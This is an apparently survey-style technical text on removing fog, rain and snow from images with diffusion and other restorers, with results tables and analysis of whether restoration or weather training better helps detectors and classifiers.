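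*WeatherCycle* (2025) handles haze, rain and low light with one framework. Like LCDiff, it works mainly on the brightness channel. It uses a Fourier transform, which represents an image as wave patterns, each with a strength (amplitude) and a position (phase). Swapping only the amplitudes between unpaired images transfers some of the haze or rain and keeps most of the layout. Swapping the whole brightness channel would also copy one street's layout onto the other.

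The most recent work, *Cyclone* (July 2026), presents a latent diffusion model for editing the weather in driving images. Latent diffusion saves computation by running on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then expands to full size, but compression can lose details only a few pixels wide. Cyclone learns from unpaired images under cycle-consistency constraints and also uses knowledge from models that relate images to text. A single framework covers multiple kinds of weather. The paper also transfers this ability to a video model so that successive frames match.

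Cyclone's abstract reports more realistic images than earlier methods, with better preserved structure, and consistent improvements on several driving perception tasks. A weather editor can add weather to a recognizer's training images or remove it from camera images before recognition. The abstract gives no figures and doesn't attribute the improvements to either use, so it isn't evidence that removing weather with Cyclone helps an unchanged recognizer.

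*RealWeather* (2026) also edits driving video in both directions, but it builds its own pairs in stages:

1. It starts from approximate clear versions of real bad-weather videos and learns to turn these back into the real ones.
2. It uses this ability to add realistic weather to the approximate clear videos, then learns the reverse step, from bad weather to clear.
3. It applies the reverse step to the real bad-weather videos. The resulting clear versions are more realistic than the first ones, and it continues training on them.

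One advantage of this order is that the training target in step 1 is real weather, so a crude input does less harm than a crude target would. In steps 2 and 3, the training data includes clear versions that the system itself produced, so a systematic error can persist, as with pseudo-labels.

### Adapting the restorer during a video

All these methods need images of the new weather before the system goes into use, but a vehicle may encounter snow and fog together for the first time while driving. *Genuine Knowledge from Practice* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents Diff-TTA, which updates a video restorer's parameters while it runs and leaves the recognizer unchanged.

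Diff-TTA is a conditional diffusion restorer that processes short clips. It learns from pairs of clear and degraded video, much as WeatherDiff learns from pairs of patches, but the noise in neighbouring frames is related. If e_i is independent Gaussian noise for frame i, the noise the model uses is

n_i = 0.1 · e_i + 0.6 · n_(i−1) + 0.3 · e_(i−1)

The method also runs a similar pass backwards through the clip, then rescales the result to the usual noise strength. Each pass gives fresh noise only a tenth of the weight. Starting noise influences which details a diffusion model fills in, so using similar noise across frames should make those details flicker less.

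During use, the system restores the first clip without any adaptation. For each later clip it does the following:

1. Reset the network to its original trained parameters.
2. Take the previous clip and its restoration, and cut a few tubelets out of both. A tubelet is a small patch followed through several frames.
3. Add noise to the restored tubelets and let the network predict that noise, with the degraded tubelets as its guide.
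4. Update the parameters once to reduce the prediction error.
5. Run one denoising step on the current clip with the updated network. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the clip is finished.

The updates run during the several steps that diffusion already needs for each clip, and they take little computation because they use only a few tubelets. Yang and colleagues say that Diff-TTA is 90 times as efficient as WeatherDiff.

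The target in step 3 is the network's own restoration of the previous clip. If snow remained in that restoration, the update trains the network to treat snow as part of a clear tubelet. Resetting the parameters prevents errors from building up in the network, but they can still pass from one clip to the next through the restored tubelets. The method therefore depends on a first restoration that is at least partly right, and it seems better suited to weather that resembles the training weather than to entirely new weather.

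The test results match this expectation. Yang and colleagues report better results than competing methods on familiar weather, which included rain, haze and snow. They also report good generalization to unseen weather in synthetic and real videos, including rain streaks with raindrops and snow with fog. Snow with fog is a new combination of known types, so success there is little evidence that the method would handle a type with no counterpart in training, such as a sandstorm. Their plot also shows the network's features for unseen weather moving closer to those for familiar weather after adaptation. This is consistent with their explanation, but features can move closer together without the restored image getting better.

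### Adding noise to an image and removing it again

Input adaptation starts from a model trained only on clear images, so in principle the kind of weather shouldn't matter. *Back to the Source* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares two such methods, DiffPure and the paper's own DDA (diffusion-driven adaptation).

DiffPure came first, as a defence against adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes to an image that make a classifier fail. It adds Gaussian noise to the image up to a chosen level, 150 in Gao and colleagues' tests, and then uses a diffusion model to bring the noise back down to level 0. The added noise masks the attack, and the model rebuilds the image using what it has learned about clean images.

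The noise must be strong enough to hide the corruption, which otherwise stays in the image, but weak enough to preserve the object that the classifier has to identify. If the noise destroys the object, the diffusion model fills in plausible content that was not in the original image. The method works well only if some noise level meets both conditions.

Such a level exists for sensor noise. Diffusion models usually store pixel values on a scale from −1 (black) to 1 (white). Suppose the test image has random pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the method adds noise up to the level ᾱ = 0.5. The noising formula multiplies the image by √0.5, or 0.71, which reduces the pixel noise to 0.28. It then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.71. The combined noise has a standard deviation of 0.76, only 8% more than a clean image would have at this level. If the pixel noise is Gaussian,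 the result is equivalent to a clean image at ᾱ = 0.46, which the diffusion model has learned to denoise.

If fog brightens the image by the same 0.4, the offset also shrinks to 0.28, but it has the same sign at every pixel. Averaging over a block of 16 × 16 pixels reduces the standard deviation of the added noise to 0.71/16, or 0.044, and the fog's offset is 6.4 times that. A network that combines evidence from neighbouring pixels can therefore measure the block's brightness accurately, and it will rebuild the block at about that brightness.

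The same calculation works for any mark of strength a that covers n pixels. After noising, it exceeds the averaged noise by this many standard deviations:

a · √n · √(ᾱ / (1 − ᾱ))

At ᾱ = 0.5 the last factor is 1, which gives these values:

| Mark on the image | Strength a | Pixels n | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise at one pixel | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Thin rain streak | 0.4 | 50 | 2.8 |
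| Snowflake, 5 × 5 pixels | 1.0 | 25 | 5.0 |
| Fog over a block of 16 × 16 pixels | 0.4 | 256 | 6.4 |
| Contrast of the car with the road at 100 m in fog, 16 × 16 pixels | 0.08 | 256 | 1.3 |

The last row comes from the street example, where fog with β = 0.02 reduces the contrast between the car and the road to 0.04 on the scale from 0 to 1, or 0.08 on the scale used here. Noise at this level nearly hides the car but leaves the fog clearly visible. Adding more noise makes this worse, because reducing the fog to one standard deviation would require lowering ᾱ to about 0.024, and the car's contrast would then be only 0.2 standard deviations.

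The diffusion model may remove a mark that stands out from the noise, because its output also depends on what clear images usually contain. A row of parallel white streaks is unusual, so the model may remove it even at 2.8 standard deviations. A foggy scene, by contrast, can look like an ordinary pale, low-contrast photograph. Gao and colleagues suggest that their diffusion model's training set, ImageNet, may already include images with such global effects, in which case the model would not treat fog as an error. Anyone training a diffusion model for a street system should therefore remove foggy frames from its training set, although pale scenes without fog will remain.

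### DDA: keeping the coarse structure of the scene

DDA tries to escape the trade-off by guiding the reverse process with the test image. It uses a low-pass filter φ, which shrinks an image by a factor of D and enlarges it again, so that only the coarse structure remains. The default is D = 4. With y as the test image, the algorithm is:

1. Add Gaussian noise to y up to a chosen level N.
2. Let the diffusion model take one ordinary denoising step, which gives a proposal for the next image, x̂_(t−1).
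3. From the current noisy image, estimate the finished image x̂_0, as in deterministic sampling.
4. Compare the coarse structure of the estimate with that of the test image, and shift the proposal to reduce the difference: x_(t−1) = x̂_(t−1) − w · ∇‖φ(y) − φ(x̂_0)‖
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 down to level 0.
6. Run the classifier on both the test image and the restored image, average the two sets of probabilities, and choose the class with the highest average.

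The constant w sets the strength of the guidance, and ∇ stands for the gradient.

Step 6 protects against bad restorations. Suppose the classifier gives "bus" 0.60 and "tram" 0.30 on the foggy original, but "bus" 0.25 and "tram" 0.35 on the restored image. The averages are 0.425 and 0.325, so the answer is still "bus". A confident prediction affects the average more than an uncertain one, so no threshold is needed. Gao and colleagues also tried using only the image on which the classifier was more confident, which worked about as well. Blending the images themselves worked less well.

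Guidance made a large difference for noise. On images with shot noise, the random variation that comes from counting photons, ResNet-50 scored 19.5% when the method only added and removed noise, and 48.7% when it also used guidance. Both scores are for the restored image alone.

But guidance makes fog harder to remove. A filter that averages blocks of 4 × 4 pixels reduces pixel noise from 0.4 to 0.1, so step 4 hardly pulls the noise back into the image. The filter leaves a fog offset of 0.4 unchanged. Whenever the diffusion model darkens the scene towards clear weather, the difference in coarse brightness causes the guidance to push the image back towards the fog. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that guidance limits adaptation on some corruptions.

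Their ablations show a similar conflict for other damage that extends over many pixels. Halving the guidance strength hardly changed ResNet-50's accuracy on shot noise (48.7% to 48.2%), but raised it from 32.3% to 38.0% on images with elastic distortion and from 12.0% to 17.9% on images blurred as if by frosted glass. A coarser filter (D = 8) raised accuracy on the distorted and frosted-glass images even more, but lowered it to 40.4% on shot noise. No single setting was best for every kind of damage, and someone restoring images in unseen weather can't know in advance which to choose.

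These are Gao and colleagues' accuracies on ImageNet-C, averaged over all 15 corruptions at severity 5, the strongest:

| Classifier | Clean images (%) | Corrupted, untreated (%) | DiffPure (%) | DDA, restored image only (%) | DDA, averaged predictions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.6 | 18.7 | 16.8 | 28.4 | 29.7 |
| Swin-T | 81.2 | 33.1 | 24.8 | 34.6 | 40.0 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.1 | 39.3 | 28.8 | 39.3 | 44.2 |
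| Swin-B | 83.4 | 40.5 | 28.9 | 38.6 | 44.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.9 | 45.6 | 32.7 | 42.8 | 49.4 |

DDA raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 11 points, recovering about a fifth of the accuracy lost to the corruptions. Better classifiers gained less, and ConvNeXt-B recovered a tenth of its lost accuracy. DiffPure made all five classifiers less accurate.

For the three ConvNeXt and larger Swin models in the lower rows, using the restored image alone was no better than using the corrupted original, and for two of them it was worse. Their whole gain comes from averaging the predictions for the two images. Averaging two different predictions often helps a classifier even when neither image has been restored, so a useful control would be to average the predictions for the corrupted image and its mirror image. If that gave a similar gain, much of DDA's benefit for strong classifiers would have little to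 do with diffusion.

Gao and colleagues also tested ten corruptions that other researchers had chosen for being unlike those in ImageNet-C. DDA raised ResNet-50's accuracy on these from 25.8% to 29.4%, but slightly lowered that of Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T. On watermarked photographs, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 47.4% to 58.3%. Watermarks are thin, local marks, which guidance through a coarse filter does little to preserve.

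DDA struggles with fog, frost and snow. Breaking down the results by corruption, Gao and colleagues report that diffusion cleans up local damage such as pixel noise but fails to recover the original image from global damage such as fog and snow. Averaging the predictions prevents what they call catastrophic drops on fog, which is useful in a system that has to cope with any input, but it does not remove the fog from the image.

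The diffusion model can also add details that weren't in the original image. When Gao and colleagues ran it on undamaged photographs, the results were almost identical to the originals, but a picture of a peacock gained new details. DDA took 13.5 seconds per image on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. A faster sampler reduced this to 2.4 seconds but lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 29.7% to 27.0%. DDA processes each image independently, so it doesn't get faster as it processes more images. However, the order and mixture of the images don't affect its results, whereas methods that keep updating the recognizer, such as Tent, can fail when similar images arrive together.

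### GDA: guidance from the recognizer

A natural response to the fog problem is to stop holding the output to the input's brightness. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *GDA*, replace DDA's low-pass guidance with three losses. At every denoising step, they compute these on the estimate of the finished image and use the gradient to adjust the next one:

- **Style.** CLIP, the model that matches images with texts, compares the estimate with a prompt such as "real photo". The guidance increases the similarity.
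- **Content.** The diffusion network turns each patch of the estimate and of the test image into a vector of features. The loss is low if a patch's vector resembles the one from the same place in the test image more than those from other places. This preserves the layout without fixing the brightness.
- **Marginal entropy.** The system makes 16 altered copies of the estimate, for instance by rotating it or reducing its number of colours. It runs the classifier on all of them, averages the probabilities and computes the entropy of the average, H = −Σ p̄ · ln p̄. This is low if the classifier is confident and gives the same answer for all copies.

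Averaging the predictions lets the loss account for disagreement between copies. With two copies and two classes, if the classifier gives "car" 0.9 on both copies, the entropy of the average is 0.33. If it gives "car" 0.9 on one and "truck" 0.9 on the other, each prediction is just as confident, but the average is 0.5 for each class and the entropy rises to 0.69. The loss therefore moves the image away from points where a small change would alter the predicted class.

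After the last step, an entropy filter compares the entropy of the classifier's predictions on the restored and original images. GDA uses the restored image only if it gives lower entropy, and otherwise uses the original. DDA instead averages the two predictions.

Each loss has a weakness in bad weather. A foggy photograph is also a real photo, so the prompt does little to guide the model toward removing the fog. The entropy loss and the filter both rely on the classifier's confidence, which can be high even when its prediction is wrong. If the classifier mistakes a foggy bus for a ship, the guidance can make the image more like a ship, and the filter will then accept the result. Using the classifier's gradient also ties the restored image to that classifier, so GDA loses the advantage of one restoration serving several recognizers. The update printed in the paper adds the gradient of the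 summed losses, which would raise the entropy, so anyone implementing GDA from the paper should check the signs.

### Noise and weather compared

Tsai and colleagues report separate ImageNet-C scores for groups of corruptions, which makes it possible to test the argument about noise and fog. The noise group contains three kinds of pixel noise. The weather group contains snow, frost, fog and a change in brightness. These are the accuracies at severity 3, the middle strength:

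| Classifier | Group | Untreated (%) | DiffPure (%) | DDA, ten steps (%) | GDA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Noise | 23.6 | 17.0 | 33.4 | 37.0 |
| ResNet-50 | Weather | 45.1 | 11.4 | 39.7 | 46.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Noise | 64.2 | 56.3 | 66.2 | 79.0 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Weather | 64.7 | 45.5 | 65.9 | 67.8 |
| Swin-T | Noise | 57.6 | 44.9 | 50.4 | 64.3 |
| Swin-T | Weather | 59.7 | 35.6 | 50.1 | 62.2 |

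For every method and classifier, accuracy changed more favourably on noise than on weather. With ResNet-50, DDA gained 9.8 points on noise and lost 5.4 on weather, while GDA gained 13.4 on noise and 1.4 on weather. GDA was the only method that improved all three classifiers in the weather group, by 1.4 to 3.2 points. These results fit the calculation above and suggest that dropping the low-pass guidance helps somewhat.

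The comparison may be unfair to DDA. Tsai and colleagues ran DDA with ten steps instead of the usual 50, and their description of the baseline doesn't mention averaging predictions, which normally limits losses like these. For the results over all corruptions at severity 5, they instead list DDA's original scores, and GDA leads by only 2.1 points with ResNet-50 and 0.6 with ConvNeXt-T.

Several of the figures are also uncertain. Another table in the same paper lists ResNet-50's untreated weather score as 43.0% instead of 45.1%, which would raise GDA's gain from 1.4 to 3.5 points. Ten-step DDA's average for ResNet-50 is 38.9% in the main table, above the untreated 37.3%, but 36.9% in the detailed table. The lower figure is probably right, because the detailed group scores average to 36.9%. DiffPure's 11.4% is also doubtful. Its average for ResNet-50 is 15.8% at severity 3, lower than the 16.8%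 that Gao and colleagues measured at severity 5, although milder damage should be easier to handle. The large weather losses with ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T still support the conclusion that DiffPure is unsuitable for weather.

GDA's small gain on weather depends on its loss weights, which Tsai and colleagues chose separately for each test set. On a set of drawings, paintings and other renditions of objects, GDA raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 37.0% to 44.5% with the best weights, but halving the entropy loss's weight reduced this to 38.9%. A developer preparing for unseen weather has no labelled images of it for tuning the weights, so the gain may be smaller in practice. The weather results may also apply less well to roads, because ImageNet-C's fog doesn't thicken with distance.

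GDA takes 3.5 seconds per image, and ten-step DDA takes 2.1. Tent, which updates the recognizer instead of the image, scored 49.7% with ResNet-50 on the weather group, about 3 points above GDA.

The accuracies for DDA and GDA come from image classification, usually of one main object that fills much of the picture. Tsai and colleagues list object detection as future work. Detection would require changes to the method. A detector predicts a separate set of boxes for each image, so the system would have to match boxes between the two images before averaging their confidences, and entropy would have to cover many objects at once. The distant car is also harder than a photograph of a single car, because noise that leaves a large object recognizable can hide one that is 16 pixels wide.

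## Testing whether restoration improves recognition

The tests of DDA and GDA used classifiers trained on clean images. They show how much changing the test image helps such a classifier, but not whether training it on bad-weather images would have helped more. A developer choosing between changing the test images and training on bad-weather images needs results for both on the same test set.

### Four scores and a ceiling

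The test uses two recognizers of the same design, one trained only on clear-weather images and the other on both clear and weather-degraded images. Both process every test image twice, once as the camera recorded it and once after restoration. Their performance on clear images of the same scenes serves as the upper bound.

| | Degraded images | Restored images | Clear images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-trained recognizer | No remedy | Restoration alone | Ceiling |
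| Weather-trained recognizer | Weather training alone | Both remedies | Check for losses in clear weather |

Four comparisons matter:

- Degraded against restored images, with the clear-trained recognizer, gives the effect of restoration alone.
- The clear-trained against the weather-trained recognizer, both on degraded images, gives the effect of weather training alone.
- Degraded against restored images, with the weather-trained recognizer, shows whether a restorer is still worth running after weather training.
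- The clear-trained recognizer on restored images against the weather-trained one on degraded images shows which remedy is better if the developer can use only one.

The two recognizers should have the same number of training images and the same length of training. Otherwise, a gain could come from extra data and be unrelated to weather. One way to keep the number of images equal is to replace some clear images with degraded versions of the same scenes. The tester should also tune the confidence threshold separately for each of the four cells.

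The restorer's training images and the test images must come from different sources. As with Foggy Cityscapes, a high score on fog from the restorer's own simulator is weak evidence that it works on real fog. Shared scenes are also a problem, because the restorer may fill in a hidden part of a street from training photographs of that street. The same separation is needed for the weather-trained recognizer, because the comparison favours weather training if only the recognizer has trained on the test simulator's fog.

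### Why restoration adds no information, and how it can still help

The data processing inequality, from information theory, is the formal version of the earlier point that a restorer can't add any new observation of the street. Let y be the content of the scene (for example, whether it contains a pedestrian), x the foggy image and z the restored one. Then

I(x; y) ≥ I(z; y)

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The random starting noise of a diffusion model doesn't change this, because it has no connection with the street.

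*Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) states a similar result for errors: an optimal classifier gains nothing from processing the data first. Running a restorer and then a recognizer is itself a way to recognize foggy images, so the best possible recognizer for foggy images must do at least as well. Restoration can also lose information. If a restorer turns both a faint pedestrian and an empty patch of road into clean road, no recognizer can tell them apart afterwards.

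But the theorem compares the best possible recognizer for foggy images with the best possible one for restored images. A recognizer trained on clear images isn't the best one for fog, so restoration can improve its results by bringing foggy images closer to its training images. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, call such a gain "trivially expected" as long as the processing reduces the gap between test and training images. Restoration can also create a new gap by smearing textures or adding halos around objects.

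Turgeman and Tirer's main result concerns a recognizer that has trained on degraded images, but on a limited number of them. They study a simple case with two classes. Each image is a list of d numbers, made up of the average image of its class plus Gaussian noise. The classifier estimates both averages from N labelled examples per class and assigns a new image to the nearer one. Its error rate is approximately

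Q( √S / √(1 + (1 + d/(2S))/N + d/(4S·N²)) )

Here S measures how far apart the classes are relative to the noise, and Q(a) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds a. The processing step reduces the d numbers to k without reducing the distance between the class averages, so it mostly discards noise. The error formula stays the same, with k in place of d.

When S = 2.25, d = 2,000 and k = 1,000, the processing lowers the error from about 26% to 20% with 100 training examples per class, but only from 7.1% to 6.9% with 10,000. The ideal classifier, which knows the true averages, has an error of 6.7% with or without processing. The gain shrinks as the training set grows, but Turgeman and Tirer prove that it remains above zero for any finite number of examples, provided both classes have the same number.

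They also prove that the processing step can be learned from unlabelled images. This result is the closest parallel to weather restoration, where a restorer learns from pairs of degraded and clear images without object labels. The restorer's parameters encode information about clear scenes that a recognizer trained on few labelled foggy images may lack. However, the processing in the proof preserves the whole difference between the classes, and a weather restorer is not guaranteed to do so.

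Turgeman and Tirer's experiments fit the theory. In one, they added the same level of Gaussian noise to the training and test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, then denoised both with a model trained on 15,000 separate clean images without labels. Classifiers trained on the denoised images made fewer errors than those trained on the noisy ones, but the advantage shrank with large training sets. The experiments didn't involve weather or a diffusion restorer, so they support the general argument but don't show how large any gain in fog would be.

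### Early doubts

Researchers did not systematically test whether restoration improves recognition until deep networks had become standard for both. *UG2* (Vidal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) introduced a benchmark of about 159,000 labelled frames from drone videos, glider videos and controlled ground recordings. It tested four unchanged classifiers on the frames before and after deblurring them or increasing their resolution, but did not test weather removal.

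The results depended on the quality of the original video. On the drone and glider videos, which were often shaky or blurred, restoration made the classifier better at naming at least one correct class in more than 60% of the experiments. On the clearer ground videos, it made the classifier worse in more than 60%, sometimes by over 16%. This is another reason to test a weather restorer on clear images as well. Vidal and colleagues also recommend training a restorer partly on data from outside the benchmark.

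A year later, Pei, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Does Haze Removal Help CNN-based Image Classification?*, carried out a more direct test. They added haze at five strengths to Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 257 classes, and applied eight haze removers. They also collected 4,610 real hazy photographs. These are the results for AlexNet in the densest synthetic haze:

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy (%) |
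|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | 71.7 |
| Clear | Hazy | 21.7 |
| Clear | Dehazed, best method | 42.5 |
| Hazy | Hazy | 51.9 |

Haze removal recovered 21 of the 50 points lost, and training on hazy images recovered 30. This was already strong evidence that restoration can greatly help a classifier trained on clear images and still help less than training on hazy ones. The comparison somewhat favours training, because the training images had the same strength of haze as the test images, whereas a real system would have to cope with all strengths.

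Pei and colleagues removed the haze from both the training and the test images and trained a new classifier. It was about as accurate as one trained and tested on hazy images. The same was true of two other networks and of the results on the real photographs. They did not test the classifier trained on hazy images on dehazed ones.

Pei and colleagues explain this result by saying that haze removal adds no new information. That can't be the whole explanation, since Turgeman and Tirer's later work shows that processing can help when the training set is limited. The age of the methods is another likely reason, because five of the eight followed hand-written rules and so used little knowledge from other images. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that better haze-removal methods might help.

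They also ranked the eight methods by the accuracy of the retrained classifiers and compared this ranking with the rankings by PSNR and SSIM. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, varied with the strength of the haze, from −0.31 to 0.36 for PSNR and from −0.52 to 0.69 for SSIM. With only eight methods, even 0.69 could be due to chance.

### Drones in synthetic fog

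*A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete recent test and fills all four cells. The task is detecting small drones against the sky, which resembles finding the distant car because the target covers few pixels. The images were restored with DehazeFormer, which is a single-pass transformer, not a diffusion model.

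The researchers trained three sizes of the detector YOLO11 on clear images. They then trained further copies after replacing 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of those images with foggy versions, which kept the number of training images the same. The fog had five strengths, set by the scattering coefficient β, which has no unit here because the depth estimates were relative. At the farthest points of a scene, transmission (the fraction of light that reaches the camera without being scattered) is 0.67 for β = 0.4, 0.20 for β = 1.6 and 0.03 for β = 3.6.

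Pouladi and colleagues show their detection scores only in charts, but they list exact scores for tracking, in which a second program links the detector's boxes from frame to frame. The measure is MOTA (multiple object tracking accuracy):

MOTA = 1 − (missed objects + false alarms + identity switches) / true objects

A perfect tracker scores 1, and one that finds nothing scores 0. False alarms can push the score below zero. The next table averages the published scores for the tracker ByteTrack over the three detectors and four videos, in the heaviest fog (β = 3.6):

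| | Foggy video | Restored video | Clear video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-trained detectors | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Fog-trained detectors (100% foggy images) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Restoration more than tripled the score of the clear-trained detectors, from 0.10 to 0.34. Training the detectors on fog instead raised the score to 0.51 without a restorer, and adding the restorer to the fog-trained detectors made no useful difference. A developer who can retrain the detector is therefore better off training it on fog without a restorer. If the detector can't be retrained, for example because it is a sealed commercial product, restoration is well worth trying in fog this thick.

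The choice looks different in thinner fog:

| | β = 0.4, foggy | β = 0.4, restored | β = 1.6, foggy | β = 1.6, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-trained detectors | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Fog-trained detectors (100%) | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Light fog barely lowered the scores of detectors trained on clear images, and restoration lowered them further. In moderate fog, restoration raised their scores. Judging by image quality, one would expect restoration to help more in light fog than in moderate fog. On another set of drone images, DehazeFormer reached a PSNR of 39.3 dB in the lightest fog and only 23.9 dB in the heaviest, where it helped tracking most.

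Detectors don't need to be trained only on foggy images either. Pouladi and colleagues used three training sets for tracking, and detectors trained on the set in which half the images were foggy averaged 0.81 on clear video, the best result of the three. In the heaviest fog, the same detectors scored 0.49, and restoration lowered this to 0.44.

Scores on the clear videos can't serve as an upper limit here, since the clear-trained detectors scored higher in light fog (0.76) than in clear air (0.69). The cause is one difficult video, on which they scored close to zero even in clear air. The largest of these detectors scored −0.23 there, so its errors outnumbered the real drones. Light fog probably hid some of the background that caused false alarms. Without that video, the clear-trained detectors score 0.91 in clear air and 0.93 in light fog. Excluding it doesn't change the decision. In the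 heaviest fog, the clear-trained detectors then score 0.14 before restoration and 0.46 after it, while the fog-trained detectors score 0.64 before and 0.63 after.

Averages over four videos are rough, and individual results varied widely. On one video in the heaviest fog, the largest clear-trained detector found nothing before restoration, scoring 0, and its score fell to −0.58 afterward. On the same video, restoration raised the score of the fog-trained detector of that size from 0.18 to 0.71. Results also depended on the tracker. With BoT-SORT, a second tracker, restoration lowered the fog-trained detectors' average in the heaviest fog from 0.49 to 0.40.

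Pouladi and colleagues draw similar conclusions from the detection charts. Fog mainly caused detectors to miss drones, not raise false alarms. Restoration recovered part of the loss for detectors trained on clear images, while those trained on foggy images did about equally well on foggy and restored images. However, the restorer, the fog-trained detectors and the tests all used fog from one simulator, so both remedies had the same advantage and either could do worse in real fog.

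### A diffusion restorer on simulated and real weather

Xu and colleagues tested several restorers, including the diffusion model WeatherDiff, with recognition models trained on clear-weather images. Their own restorer, WeatherNet, is a single-pass system based on their formula for weather with both haze and visible particles. One network estimates the transmission, the airlight and the opacity of the rain or snow. The system uses these estimates to solve the formula for a rough clear image, which a second network refines.

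For the simulated tests, they used images from Weather30K, a dataset that they had made with the same formula. The true clear images provide a ceiling. They also tested detection on real haze from RTTS and on a set of real rain images called RIS, neither of which has matching clear images. Segmentation scores are mIoU and detection scores are mAP, both in percent:

| Restorer | Segmentation, simulated haze | Segmentation, simulated snow | Detection, simulated haze | Detection, real haze | Detection, real rain |
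|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4 | 19.7 | 33.0 | 50.1 | 21.7 |
| TransWeather | 41.8 | 23.9 | 35.4 | 37.7 | 16.7 |
| Two-stage learning | 57.2 | 40.9 | 36.4 | 50.6 | 20.4 |
| MWFormer | 57.0 | 41.6 | 35.7 | 44.2 | 22.0 |
| WGWS-Net | 63.7 | 51.1 | 36.8 | 49.7 | 17.4 |
| WeatherDiff (diffusion) | 65.5 | 52.7 | 36.0 | 49.0 | 21.3 |
| WeatherNet | 66.3 | 53.2 | 37.0 | 52.7 | 22.4 |
| True clear image | 72.7 | 72.9 | 38.1 | | |

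WeatherDiff recovered 14 of the 21 points that segmentation had lost in simulated haze, but it lowered detection scores on real haze by 1.1 points. Four of the six restorers lowered detection scores on real haze, and four lowered them on real rain. Only WeatherNet improved detection on both, by 2.6 points on haze and 0.7 on rain.

The source of the test images matters. Every restorer helped detection in simulated haze, but most harmed it in real haze, so the simulated results alone would have been misleading. The restorers had trained on Weather30K images, so the simulated tests used the kind of weather they had learned to remove. The change of source may not explain the whole difference, because the tests on real images also used a different detector and different scenes.

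On Weather30K's haze images, WeatherDiff's PSNR was 23.6 dB, 1.5 dB below TransWeather's, but its segmentation score in simulated haze was 24 points higher. TransWeather's segmentation score was lower than with no restoration. These results fit the argument that PSNR penalizes sampling, but they don't prove it, since the two restorers differ in many other ways and the segmentation test used only part of the dataset. WeatherNet, which doesn't sample, still scored slightly higher than WeatherDiff in every column.

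Xu and colleagues did not test a recognizer trained on bad weather, so their results cover only the upper row of the four-cell table. The other diffusion results (DiffUIR in the comparison with CFANet, and DDA and GDA in classification) also cover only that row. Pouladi and colleagues filled the lower row, but they used a transformer to restore the images. None of these studies shows whether a diffusion restorer would still help a recognizer trained on bad weather.

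### Higher recall, lower mAP

Another option is to retrain the detector on restored images. Saptoto, Andono and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating Weather-Adaptive Dehazing Effects on YOLOv9 Object Detection in Adverse Weather*. They trained one YOLOv9 detector on the original bad-weather photographs of DAWN and another on versions enhanced with classical methods, not diffusion. For fog they used the dark channel prior, which estimates haze from the darkest colour values in each neighbourhood. For rain, sand and snow they raised local contrast and corrected colours.

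| Images for training and testing | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | mAP50 (%) | mAP, stricter overlaps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.8 | 62.3 | 69.4 | 47.0 |
| Enhanced | 84.4 | 69.9 | 59.2 | 39.2 |

The detector trained on enhanced images found more objects and raised fewer false alarms, but its mAP fell by 10 points. Saptoto and colleagues conclude that enhancement makes objects easier to notice but harder to locate accurately. The figures don't support this well. Precision and recall normally require the same overlap of 0.5 as mAP50, so badly placed boxes should have lowered all three. They should also have lowered the stricter mAP much more than mAP50, but mAP fell by 17% and mAP50 by 15%.

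Bicycles account for about four fifths of the fall in mAP, as their score dropped from 70.0% to 20.6%. The test set has only 104 images and probably very few bicycles, since the paper's breakdown of 179 missed objects includes none. Precision and recall can also move differently from mAP because they are measured at a single confidence threshold.

Image resolution is another possible cause. Saptoto and colleagues describe shrinking the enhanced images to 416 × 416 pixels before detection, whereas the original images were 640 × 640. The lower resolution could remove the thin frame of a bicycle even if the enhancement was not at fault. They also trained each detector only once, so we don't know how much the results vary between training runs. The result is a good reason to report precision, recall and mAP for each class, but it is weak evidence that enhancement harms the placement of boxes.

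### Weather training and model adaptation

Training on bad-weather images did better than restoration in both studies that compared them directly, by Pei and colleagues and Pouladi and colleagues. Pouladi and colleagues also cite earlier work by Gupta and colleagues, which found such training generally more effective than restoration before detection. HRNet's large gain from training on ACDC is consistent with these results.

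A fair comparison uses the same weather images to train the restorer and the recognizer. If the clear image in a weather pair has object labels, they also apply to the degraded image, so the pair can train both. Many pairs have no labels, and only the restorer can learn directly from those. By Turgeman and Tirer's argument, this is when restoration is most likely to help even a weather-trained recognizer.

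Simulated weather saves labeling work because it reuses the labels of clear images, but the recognizer may learn features of the simulated fog that real fog doesn't have. Weather editors such as Cyclone and RealWeather offer more realistic training images, but an editor may delete a distant pedestrian while adding snow. The label then remains, and the recognizer trains on a false example. Someone should check a sample of the generated images against their labels before training.

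Model adaptation needs no bad-weather images in advance. It updates the recognizer's parameters on the unlabelled test images themselves. Tent does this for a batch of images at a time. Many recognizers contain normalization layers, which subtract a mean m from each feature u and divide by a standard deviation s:

u′ = (u − m) / s

Normally m and s come from the training images. Tent calculates them from the current test batch instead. It then adjusts the scale and offset that follow this step to make the recognizer's predictions more confident.

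This can undo some of the effect of fog without changing the image. In the street example, fog multiplies contrast by 0.37 at 50 m. If it weakens an edge filter's response by the same factor throughout the batch, s shrinks by that factor too, and dividing by s restores the response to its usual strength.

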